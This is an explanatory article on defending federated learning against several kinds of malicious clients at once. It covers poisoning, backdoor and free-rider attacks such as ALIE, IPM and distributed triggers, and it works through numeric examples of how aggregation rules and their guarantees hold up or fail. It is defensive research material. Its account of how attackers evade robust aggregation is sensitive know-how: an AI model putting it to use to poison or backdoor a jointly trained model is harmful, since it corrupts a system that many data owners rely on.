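# Defending federated learning when malicious clients pursue different goals at once

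## Federated training, its attackers and its standard defences

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains the shared model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type are good training data, and much of it is private. Hospitals that want a common model but cannot share patient records are another standard example.

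Federated training makes the server depend on clients it cannot check. Some may be malicious, and their goals may differ. One may try to ruin the model, while another needs it to work well except on inputs that carry a secret mark. Researchers have mostly designed and tested defences against one goal at a time, and a defence that stops each attacker alone may not stop them together.

### One round of training

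The basic procedure, federated averaging, repeats four steps.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches. For each batch $b$ it replaces $w$ by $w - \eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of the model's error) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. After one or more passes over its data it has its own version of the model, $w^k_{t+1}$.
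3. The client sends that version back or, equivalently, sends the update $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$.
4. The server takes an average, weighted by how much data each client has:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold, so a client with 600 examples counts three times as much as one with 200.

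Averaging is one aggregation rule, a method the server uses to combine the clients' updates into one. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates, including averaging, tolerates even one malicious client. If a client's weight is $\lambda$ and everyone else's contributions add up to $R$, the client can send $(V-R)/\lambda$ to make the total any $V$ it chooses.

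The server cannot answer this by inspecting the data, because federated learning is designed to keep the data away from the server. Often it should not inspect individual updates either, because they can reveal the data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, use the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has parameters that change only if the user typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words the user typed. Their remedy, secure aggregation, lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In its simplest form, each pair of phones agrees on a random vector, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random vectors cancel when the server sums the updates.

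Secure aggregation protects malicious users as well as honest ones. *CQSA* (2026) points out that a server that sees only the sum has little chance of detecting a bad update, and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) also notes that secure aggregation makes attacks harder to find and correct. Except for those that repair the finished model, the standard defences below all require individual updates to be visible. Vetting clients beforehand does not solve the problem at scale, because, as *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) argues, nobody can ensure that none of millions of participants is malicious.

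### What attackers want

An attacker's goal is what it wants from the trained model, and its method is how it produces updates to achieve that goal. Papers often conflate the two, which does little harm when there is only one attacker.

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, suggest that a company might use one to sabotage a competitor's system. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, consider this goal rather uninteresting because the attacker gains nothing afterwards and the server will notice a bad model and react. A targeted attack causes particular errors, such as misclassifying one class of image as another, and leaves other behaviour intact.

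A backdoor is a targeted attack that ties the error to a trigger, such as a few coloured pixels in the corner of an image. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) write the backdoor client's objective as the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen label to inputs with the trigger, plus the probability that it gives the correct label to inputs without it. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, and main-task accuracy, which is the share of ordinary test inputs classified correctly. A backdoor client wants both to be high, whereas an untargeted attacker wants main-task accuracy to be low.

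Two other goals get less attention. One is to make the model serve one group of people worse than another while barely changing its average accuracy. The other is to get the model without contributing to its training. Attackers with this second goal are called free-riders and, unlike most attackers, they want the other clients' training to succeed. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) describes clients that have no data, or do not want to use their computing time, and send a fake update to collect the reward. A crude fake is a set of random numbers. A better one is the difference between the last two global models the client received, which is the previous round's average update, rescaled.

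### How they attack

A malicious client can corrupt its training data and then train honestly on it (data poisoning), or it can alter the training or the update directly (model poisoning). Seven attack methods recur in the experiments on mixed attackers.

- Sign flipping: the client reverses the sign of its gradient, so that its training climbs the loss instead of descending it. It needs to know nothing about other clients.
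- Added noise: the client adds random numbers to its update. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, used noise with a mean and variance of 0.1.
- Label flipping: the client trains on wrong labels. In a common version with $L$ classes numbered from 0, label $l$ becomes $L-l-1$, so that in digit recognition every 0 turns into a 9 and every 1 into an 8.
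- Small coordinated shifts, or ALIE (from the title *A Little Is Enough*): the malicious clients estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter across clients, and all send $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that some honest clients lie further out.
- Inner-product manipulation, or IPM: the malicious clients send $-\epsilon$ times the average honest update. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, aimed to make the inner product of the combined update and the true gradient negative, which means that the model steps in a direction that raises the loss.
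- Local model poisoning, or LMP: in each round the malicious clients solve an optimisation problem to find the updates that, after aggregation, push the model furthest against the direction it would otherwise have taken.
- Distributed backdoors, or DBA: several clients split one trigger between them. Each trains on its own piece, and the attacker later uses the assembled trigger.

Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and use ALIE. They are two short of a majority, so they need a value that two honest clients will probably exceed. That leaves 48 of 50 clients, or 0.96, below it, which corresponds to $z = 1.75$ in a table of the normal distribution. If all 24 send $\mu + 1.75\sigma$, their value is likely to become the median. Baruch and colleagues estimated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the malicious clients' own data, so the attack doesn't require spying on other clients. They also used ALIE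 to plant a backdoor, by having the clients search for suitable parameters within the same range instead of taking the largest shift available. Label flipping can also serve different goals. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, class it as targeted when the client swaps specific labels and as untargeted when it shuffles them at random.

Local model poisoning (LMP) is the attack most closely tailored to the defence. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, can include the server's actual aggregation rule in the optimisation problem. Fang and colleagues did this against Krum, a rule with a robustness proof, and raised a digit classifier's error rate from 0.11 to 0.75. Attackers who guessed the rule wrongly still did damage in some cases.

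DBA's reported advantage deserves more scrutiny than it has had. Xie and colleagues reported in 2020 that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a split trigger still had an 89% attack success rate 50 rounds after the attack, against 21% for a single attacker with the whole trigger. This compared four malicious clients with one, yet many later papers took it as proof that splitting helps. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reran a setting of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and added a test with four clients that all used the whole trigger. After 100 rounds of honest training, the four clients with pieces kept 8.5 percentage points more attack success than the lone attacker, while the four with the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more. Most of the advantage came from having more attackers, though splitting did help by up to 18.5 points when the pieces sat in the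 corners of the image.

Researchers who study mixed attackers can make the same mistake. Adding a second kind of attacker usually also increases the number of attackers. Separating the effect of the mix from the effect of the number requires a matched control, a run that differs from the mixed run only in which kinds of attacker it includes.

### How the standard defences decide what to trust

The oldest defences assume that most clients are honest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two of these in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, both of which treat each parameter separately. With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. With the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed share of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest.

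A five-client example from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta shows how much the median helps. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for some parameter, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, while the average of all five is −1.14. The median is −0.1, which is much closer to the honest average but still has the wrong sign. The median stayed within the range of honest values, but that range included zero, so the attackers could reverse the sign just by pushing the result to the lower end of the range.

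Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most $c$ of the $m$ clients are malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $m-c-2$ nearest other updates, then keeps only the update with the smallest total. Krum assumes that an update close to many others cannot be very harmful, even if a malicious client sent it. However, identical malicious updates lie at distance zero from one another and so form their own cluster. This is why IPM with a small $\epsilon$ beats Krum, whereas large values work against the median.

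A distance over millions of parameters also hides a big change in one of them. Bulyan addresses this by combining the two ideas. The server runs Krum repeatedly to select up to $m-2c$ updates, then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to their median. But the conditions behind Bulyan's guarantee allow only 11 malicious clients out of 50, compared with 23 for Krum.

These limits apply to the clients in a given round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10, at least half of the sample will be malicious in about one round in forty. Li, Ngai and Voigt avoided this random variation by making every client take part in every round, but real systems with millions of phones can't do that.

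Under norm bounding, the server shrinks any update longer than a set limit down to that limit. This counters backdoor clients that scale up their updates. A lone backdoor client in a large crowd has to multiply its update by a large factor (Xie, Huang and colleagues used 100 in some tests) for it to survive the averaging. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that scaling got 50% attack success with 8 malicious clients, where ordinary data poisoning needed 400. Norm bounding doesn't change an update's direction, so an attacker with enough clients can still plant a backdoor over many rounds.

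In FLTrust, the server holds a small trusted dataset, called root data, and uses it to compute its own update $\Delta_0$ each round. It weights each client's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and $\Delta_0$, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It also rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ before averaging. The weighting defeats sign flipping, but a backdoor update that mostly agrees with honest training may still succeed. The defence also depends on how well the root data represent the clients' data.

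Unlike Krum, which favours updates that resemble others, FoolsGold has the server keep a history of each client's updates and lower the weight of clients whose histories are too alike. It assumes that honest clients differ and that one attacker's fake accounts all push the model the same way. Malicious clients with different goals can therefore be harder for FoolsGold to detect, because their updates need not look alike.

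The last group of defences repairs the finished model. Pruning removes neurons that hardly respond when the server runs clean inputs through the model, since these may be there for the trigger. The server may then fine-tune what remains. Neuron clipping caps neurons' outputs so that a trigger cannot drive a few of them to extreme values. Neither repair can restore accuracy that an untargeted attack destroyed during training. Lian and colleagues found that models trained on pieces of a trigger respond to their best single piece at a median of 86% of their full-trigger success, against 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. A repair tested only on the whole trigger may therefore leave pieces that still activate the backdoor.

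| Defence | What the server needs besides the current updates | Attack the designers had in view |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | An honest majority | Arbitrary updates that spoil training |
| Trimmed mean | An upper bound on the malicious share | Arbitrary updates that spoil training |
| Krum | An upper bound on malicious clients | Arbitrary updates that spoil training |
| Bulyan | An upper bound, at about a quarter or less | Large changes hidden in few parameters |
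| Norm bounding | A limit on update length | Backdoors that rely on oversized updates |
| FLTrust | Root data | Mainly untargeted attacks; early tests included a scaled backdoor |
| FoolsGold | Each client's past updates | Many fake clients with a common aim |
| Pruning or clipping neurons | Some clean data, and access to the model's neurons | Backdoors |

### When honest clients differ

The majority rules all assume that honest updates cluster together. This is reasonable if every client's data are a random sample from one pool, because each client's loss $F_k(w)$ then equals the overall loss $f(w)$ on average, and honest updates differ only by chance. McMahan and colleagues pointed out from the start that data on phones do not meet this condition. A client's data reflect one person's habits, so $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. Such data are called non-IID (not independent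 and identically distributed). Their distribution differs from client to client, so honest updates differ by more than chance.

If a client holds only pictures of the digit 9, its honest update pushes the model towards predicting "9", which is also what a targeted attacker might want. Krum treats both updates as outliers. The trimmed mean tends to drop values that are specific to a rare kind of user, so it can accidentally produce the unfairness that some attackers seek. ALIE also becomes easier, because a larger $\sigma$ among the honest clients leaves more room for a shift of $z\sigma$.

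Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) tested eight aggregation rules against five attacks and found that every rule performed significantly worse on non-IID data. Some rules failed even without malicious clients. Lin and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit so that most clients held a single digit. They noted that free-riders are harder to detect when honest updates also differ from one another, although one of their detectors still found a free-rider that sent random numbers. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), likewise concludes that non-IID data both help poisoning attacks and weaken robust aggregation. FoolsGold is the exception because it relies on differences between honest clients. If their data were all alike, it would start to flag them as suspicious.

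### Describing a mixture

Mixed attackers are malicious clients in the same training run whose goals or methods differ, whether or not they coordinate. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta Stackelberg Game* that defences built for one attack type become ineffective against such mixtures. They describe each malicious client $i$ by a triple $(\omega_1, \omega_2, \omega_3)_i$, whose entries are its goal, its method and its configuration. The configuration includes settings, trigger, target label and what the client knows about the system. One client might be (backdoor, DBA, upper-left piece of the trigger with target label 2) and another (untargeted, IPM, $\epsilon = 0.5$). The list of all the triples describes the whole attack.

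They also write a joint objective. Call the group of clients with a targeted goal $T$ and the group with an untargeted goal $U$. Together the malicious clients minimise the difference between two group averages:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{i \in T} f(w, D'_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \in U} f(w, D_i)$$

where $f$ is the average loss, $D'_i$ is a client's poisoned data and $D_i$ its ordinary data. The first part falls when the model learns the attacker's labels. The second falls when the model gets worse at its job. This treats the attackers as a single player with one score, which is a strong assumption, and it fits some mixtures much better than others.

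It fits a coordinated group that divides its labour. DBA is the familiar example, but its clients share a goal and a method and differ only in the third entry of the triple, so they are not mixed attackers under the definition above. A group could go further and have some clients lower accuracy while others plant a backdoor. Clients can coordinate by agreeing on a plan in advance or by exchanging messages in every round. Lian and colleagues note that exchanging messages requires a side channel and clients that take part at the same time. It can, however, defeat filters that examine updates one at a time. Some of the attacks they review make each malicious update smaller while preserving the sum.

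The formula describes independent attackers poorly, because no client minimises the sum. Each works on its own part and may undermine another's. An untargeted attacker destroys the model's normal behaviour, which a backdoor client needs to avoid detection and a free-rider hopes to obtain. Two backdoor clients can also conflict if they want different labels for similar triggers. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) observes that earlier experiments with several simultaneous triggers used independent ones that could not work together. Lian and colleagues call the resulting competition for the model's capacity "interference", and report that researchers have rarely measured it against a single-target attack by the same number of clients.

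The remaining case is a single client with two goals, for example one that plants a backdoor and also degrades accuracy for a particular group. The triple records only one goal per client, so here its first entry has to become a set. Such a client sends one update per round, which must serve both goals. If a defence limits the update's length or tests its direction, progress on one goal may reduce progress on the other. Two separate clients would not face this trade-off in the same form, because each sends its own update. Krum and the trimmed mean take the number of malicious clients as an input, and a client with two goals still counts as one.

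## What mathematical guarantees cover when attackers differ

The main guarantees depend on almost nothing about the attackers except their number. A proof that covers $f$ malicious clients therefore covers any mixture of goals and methods among them. In this respect the theory is broader than most experiments. But it only limits how far the attackers can move the server's result from the honest average, and some attackers can succeed without moving it far.

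### Robustness in one round and over a whole run

The definition that later work has adopted comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let $n$ be the number of clients and $f$ the number of malicious ones (the $m$ and $c$ of Krum's description above), and let $x_i$ be the vector that client $i$ sends. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

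$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. The group $S$ stands for the honest clients. The left side is the squared distance between the server's result and the honest average, and the right side is the variance of the honest updates multiplied by $\kappa$, the robustness coefficient. A smaller $\kappa$ is better.

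The inequality holds for every possible list of vectors, so the $f$ vectors outside $S$ can be anything. They might come from one attacker who runs ALIE on every machine, or from strangers who separately use ALIE, IPM, sign flipping and a backdoor. The attackers may also know the rule and have seen the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for any group $S$, because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

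Robustness concerns a single round. For a whole training run, Allouah and colleagues use $(f,\varepsilon)$-resilience: despite $f$ malicious clients, the algorithm outputs a model $\hat\theta$ with

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients. A gradient near zero means that small changes to the parameters would no longer improve the model for the honest clients on average. This is the usual target for neural networks, since nobody can guarantee finding the best possible network even without attackers.

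Robustness in each round leads to resilience over the run. If the server does gradient descent for $T$ rounds with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, then

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

Here $G^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, so it measures how non-IID their data are. $L$ limits how quickly the gradients change, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible value of the honest loss. More rounds of training shrink the second term but not the first. Because the inequality for $\kappa$ applies in each round separately, the guarantee still holds if the attackers change their mix during training.

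The theorem applies to a simpler procedure than federated averaging. In every round, every client computes one gradient on all of its data and sends it. Allouah and colleagues also proved a version for small random batches, but it holds only on average over the random draws.

### A worked example with the trimmed mean

Allouah and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean, with $f$ values dropped at each end, is robust with

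$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

Suppose seven honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter. Their average is 1.0. Four malicious clients join them, which makes 11 values in all.

| What the four malicious clients send | Values trimmed at each end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.8 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Four at −10 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Two at 0.8 and two at −10 | 4 | 0.9 |
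| Two at −10 and two at +10 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Four at −10 | 2 | −2.19 |
| Two at −10 and two at 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 |

The server trims four values at each end, leaving three. If four malicious clients send −10, it drops the four −10s at the bottom and 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 at the top, then averages 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The same three values remain if all four send 0.8, or if two send −10 and two send 0.8. If two send −10 and two send +10, their effects cancel out and the three remaining values are all 1.0.

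The proof allows much more damage than this. With $n=11$ and $f=4$, $\kappa$ is 18.7. The honest variance is 0.0143, so the proof guarantees only that the result lies within 0.52 of the honest average. The largest error that four attackers can cause here is 0.1 in either direction.

Under this rule, a mixture of attacks can never do more harm in one round than the best uniform attack. Raising any single value never lowers the trimmed mean, so the result is lowest when all four attackers send the lowest possible value and highest when they all send the highest. The same is true of the median, and both results apply to each parameter separately. Attackers who want to move a trimmed mean as far as possible therefore do best if they all send the same extreme vector, and any who pursue another goal only reduce the effect.

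If the server trims only two values at each end, two of the four −10s survive and pull the result down to −2.19. If only two of the four attackers send −10, the server removes both, and the result is 0.9 again. A rule set to tolerate too few attackers can therefore pass a test against a mixture of attackers and fail against the same number of identical ones.

### The error that no rule can avoid

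No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. For example, suppose that seven of 11 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the seven are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule has to return exactly 0. But the honest clients might instead be the four at 1 and three of those at 0. Their average is 4/7, so the answer 0 is wrong by 4/7. Dividing the square of that error by their variance, 12/49, gives $\kappa \ge 4/3$, which equals $f/(n-2f)$ when $n = 11$ and $f = 4$.

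The same ambiguity limits whole training runs. Earlier work had shown that the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to $(f/n)\,G^2$. The assumption behind that result, a fixed limit $G^2$ on how much honest gradients differ, fails even for fitting a straight line. If one client's gradient is $\theta$ and another's is 0, their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the variance grow with the overall gradient, up to $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H\|^2$. They proved that no algorithm can then guarantee an error below

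$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\delta\,G^2}{4\,\bigl(1-(2+B^2)\,\delta\bigr)}$$

where $\delta = f/n$ is the malicious share. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee anything once $\delta$ reaches $1/(2+B^2)$.

With $B=0$, the minimum error is $0.03\,G^2$ when 10% of the clients are malicious and $0.5\,G^2$ when 40% are. With $B^2=1$, the minimum error is $0.75\,G^2$ when 30% are malicious, and there is no guarantee once the share reaches one third. Doubling $G$ quadruples the minimum error for any share of malicious clients.

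The proof divides the clients into three groups. One group of $f$ clients has data that favour a distant model, another group of $f$ clients has data that favour the model at zero, and the rest lean weakly towards zero. In one situation the first group is honest and the second is malicious, and in the other the roles are reversed. The malicious clients behave just as honest clients with those data would, so the server receives identical updates in both situations, and whatever model it produces is wrong in at least one of them. The attackers in each situation are all alike, so this limit applies even when attackers do not differ. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) extends the argument to training with noisy gradients. It constructs two problems with different solutions for which a valid robust rule can return the same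 result at every step.

Experiments are consistent with the lower breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding data for a single digit, and one to nine sign-flipping clients. They tried the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates). All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

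A good $\kappa$ doesn't ensure a good model either, because the bound multiplies it by $G^2$, which can be very large. In *Fixing by Mixing*, the trimmed mean has the best $\kappa$ of the four rules when attackers are few, but its accuracy fell to 27% under sign flipping with 4 malicious clients out of 17 and very uneven MNIST data. Krum's accuracy was lowest under ALIE, at 10%, and the median's was lowest under IPM, at 19%. The most damaging attack thus depends on the rule, so attackers who don't know the rule have a reason to diversify.

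Allouah and colleagues improved all of these results with nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server first replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included. The lowest accuracy across five attacks rose to between 70% and 79%, depending on the rule. They proved that the new coefficient is at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. This bound is lower than the old $\kappa$ only if fewer than a ninth of the clients are malicious, so the proof does not explain the gain they measured with 24% malicious clients.

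### Where the guarantee stops

Resilience concerns the honest clients' loss on their own data. If none of those data contain an attacker's trigger, the model's behavior on triggered inputs has no effect on $\mathcal{L}_H$, so a model with $\varepsilon = 0$ can still contain a backdoor that works every time. For a mixture of backdoor clients and untargeted attackers, the guarantee limits their joint effect on the honest loss but does not limit the attack success rate.

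The distance limit in each round doesn't close this gap. In the trimmed-mean example, the attackers could shift one parameter by 0.1 per round. If honest training doesn't reverse the shifts, which is plausible for parameters that matter mainly for the trigger, they add up to 10 after 100 rounds. The definition also measures total distance over all parameters, so a rule can satisfy it while concentrating the error in a few of them. A stricter version, $(f,\xi)$-robust averaging, replaces the total variance of the honest updates with their variance in the direction where they differ most. This limits the size of the error in every direction, but still not its effect on the model's behaviour. Limiting that effect would require a theory of how far a backdoor has to move the model, which some work on combined defences tries to supply.

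The permitted distance also grows as honest clients' updates become more varied. An untargeted attacker who increases that variation might therefore give a backdoor client more room to influence the model, even though the inequality holds in every round.

The guarantee doesn't rule out the trimmed mean's unfairness to rare groups of users either. Suppose only the client that sent 1.2 has data from such a group. When four attackers send −10, the trimmed mean drops that client's value along with the attackers' and returns 0.9, which is well within the limit. Even the honest average, which would be a perfect result, gives that client only a seventh of the weight.

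All of this assumes that $f$ is an upper limit on the number of malicious clients in the round. Setting $f$ too high is safer than setting it too low, but it weakens the guarantee. If the server in the example allows for five attackers instead of four, the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ rises from 18.7 to 180.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, avoid the requirement that attackers be a minority by relying on root data. In their method, BR-DRAG, the server computes a reference update $r$ from 3,000 trusted examples. It then replaces each client's update $g$ with a blend of the two:

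$$v = (1-\lambda)\frac{\|r\|}{\|g\|}\,g + \lambda r, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-\cos(g,r))$$

The tests used $c = 0.5$. With this value, a sign-flipped update that points exactly away from $r$ has $\lambda = 1$, and the server replaces it with $r$. An update at right angles to $r$ has $\lambda = 0.5$, so the server keeps half of its rescaled length in its original direction. A backdoor update could well be at right angles to $r$.

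Xiao and colleagues' convergence theorem for BR-DRAG allows any share of malicious clients, but it assumes that honest updates are comparable in length to $r$ and, on average, point to the same side. Unlike the guarantees above, it also depends on the mixture of attacks. In the simpler of its two cases, the required value of $c$ depends on the average cosine between the malicious updates and $r$. If all attackers point exactly away from $r$, $c$ must be 1/2. If half of them do and the other half are at right angles to $r$, $c$ must be 2/3. A server that doesn't know the mixture can't calculate this value. In experiments with 60% of the clients malicious, BR-DRAG kept converging under added noise, sign flipping and label flipping, but each attack was tested separately.

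### Why no fixed rule is best against every attack

A rule with a worst-case guarantee isn't necessarily the best choice in each case, and Yi, You and colleagues (2023) argued in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* that no rule can be. Their example has 11 updates, seven honest and four malicious, and a server that allows for up to five attackers. In a "sneak" attack, the malicious updates lie among the honest ones but lean to one side, while in a "siege" attack they lie outside the honest ones. The server receives the 11 updates unlabelled and has no information about how widely the honest ones spread, so it cannot distinguish the two attacks.

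In the earlier example of seven 0s and four 1s, any rule that improves on plain averaging under a siege does worse than plain averaging under a sneak attack, and vice versa. Under a siege, the 0s are honest and their average is 0. Under a sneak attack, the honest clients are the four at 1 and three of those at 0, so their average is 0.57, and the other four 0s come from attackers. Plain averaging gives 0.36 in both cases. A rule that does better under the siege must return less than 0.36, which is further from 0.57, while a rule that does better under the sneak attack must return more than 0.36, which is further from 0.

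The same conflict appeared when Yi and colleagues trained a handwritten-character classifier with 35 clients, 14 of them malicious. Under sign flipping, accuracy was 4% with plain averaging and 45% with the median. Under IPM, it was 79% with plain averaging and 7% with the median.

Their answer is to let the clients choose between two candidates in every round, in two phases:

1. The server computes an inner average and an outer average. For the inner average it finds the tightest cluster of $n-f$ updates and averages them. For the outer average it finds the tightest cluster of $f$ updates, discards it, and averages the rest.
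2. Each client measures the loss of both resulting models on a fresh batch of its own data and votes for the better one. The server adopts the winner.

The inner average suits a siege, and the outer average suits a sneak attack. With seven 0s, four 1s and $f=5$, the inner average is 0, which is the correct value for a siege. The outer average is 0.67, close to the correct value of 0.57 for a sneak attack. The server offers only two candidates because, with three, honest clients could split their votes and the attackers could then decide the result.

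In the experiment with IID data and 14 malicious clients out of 35, both versions of this method kept at least 61% accuracy under all six attacks, while the best of the other rules fell to 20%. The malicious clients also voted, always for the model with the higher loss. On uneven data with seven malicious clients, the two-phase method was clearly ahead under sign flipping, but plain averaging was the best choice under IPM.

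Non-IID data could also make the vote pick the worse average. In the sneak example, three honest clients sent 0, meaning no change to the current model. They may well vote for the inner average, which leaves the model unchanged. With the four malicious votes, it would win by seven to four, although the outer average is much closer to the average of what the honest clients sent. Yi and colleagues left a theoretical guarantee for the two-phase method to future work. Another possible answer to their dilemma is to pick a rule at random, an approach that belongs to the work on combined defences.

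### When both attacks come at once

The two-phase method produces one candidate for each kind of attack, and a mixture of attacks can corrupt both candidates. In this example, the honest clients always send four 1s and three 0s, which average 0.57, and only the four attackers' values change. The server again sets $f=5$ and uses squared distance to measure how tight a cluster is.

| What the four malicious clients send | Median | Inner average | Outer average |
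|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0 (sneak) | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Four at 10 (siege) | 1 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Two at 0 and two at 10 (both) | 1 | 0.17 | 4.00 |

One of the candidates comes within 0.10 of the honest average against either attack alone, but the better candidate is off by 0.40 against the mixture. The two attackers at 0 join the three honest clients there to form the tightest cluster in the data. The inner average (0.17) is based mostly on that cluster. The outer average (4.00) excludes the cluster, as intended, but then has to include the two 10s. Honest clients would presumably vote for the inner average, which would give the sneak attackers most of what they wanted.

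All three rows have the same number of attackers, so the mixture alone causes the extra error. For the median, the mixture causes no more error than the siege and less than the sneak attack, which fits the general argument above. A mixture can therefore be harder than its parts for a defence that must first identify the attack, and easier for one that doesn't need to. These examples are single rounds with one parameter, chosen to illustrate the point. Yi and colleagues ran each attack on its own, so their experiments don't show how often this would happen in real training.

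### The truncated-quadratic rule and its mixed tests

A more recent study did test several methods at once. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, started from a weakness in two existing rules, centred clipping and Huber aggregation, which they proved to be equivalent. Both shorten the pull of a distant update but never remove it, so a group of distant attackers on the same side still biases the result. Their own rule, TQ, ignores distant updates altogether. It looks for the point $v$ that minimises

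$$\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(\|x_i - v\|), \qquad \phi(d)=\begin{cases} d^2/2 & \text{if } d\le\tau\\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } d>\tau\end{cases}$$

Beyond the threshold $\tau$ the penalty is constant, so moving $v$ towards a distant update brings no benefit. In practice the server starts from some $v$ and repeats the step

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\|x_i-v\|\le\tau}(x_i-v)$$

ten times. The ideal $\tau$ depends on the honest average and variance, which the server doesn't know. It estimates them from the median of each parameter and the typical distance from that median.

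In the trimmed-mean example, with a threshold that keeps all seven honest values and excludes −10, TQ settles at 1.0 against four attackers at −10, 0.93 against four at 0.8, and 0.96 against two of each. It removes the siege values (−10) completely but includes the sneak-attack values (0.8), just as plain averaging would.

Wang and colleagues proved that TQ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust with

$$\kappa = \frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}$$

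where $\delta$ is again the malicious share. This is 1 at a share of 10%, 4 at 20% and 14 at 30%. The trimmed mean has lower values at all three, namely 0.8, 2.7 and 7.9. Huber aggregation has exactly the same proven $\kappa$ as TQ. If $\kappa$ predicted accuracy, TQ would do no better than either of them.

The experiments came out very differently. Wang and colleagues used six attacks: random noise, ALIE, bit flipping (which reverses an update, like sign flipping), IPM, label flipping, and mimic, in which the attackers copy one honest client and so give it too much weight. They ran 20 clients on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10. To make the data non-IID, they sorted a fraction $\rho$ of it by label before dividing it among the clients. The table gives each rule's lowest percentage accuracy across the six attacks.

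| Data and malicious clients | TQ | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Geometric median | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 of 20 | 95.0 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 12.6 | 21.6 | 9.8 |
| MNIST, 6 of 20 | 93.4 | 86.8 | 75.4 | 50.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| MNIST, 7 of 20 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 31.7 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 25 | 67.4 | 59.9 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 58.8 | 11.3 |
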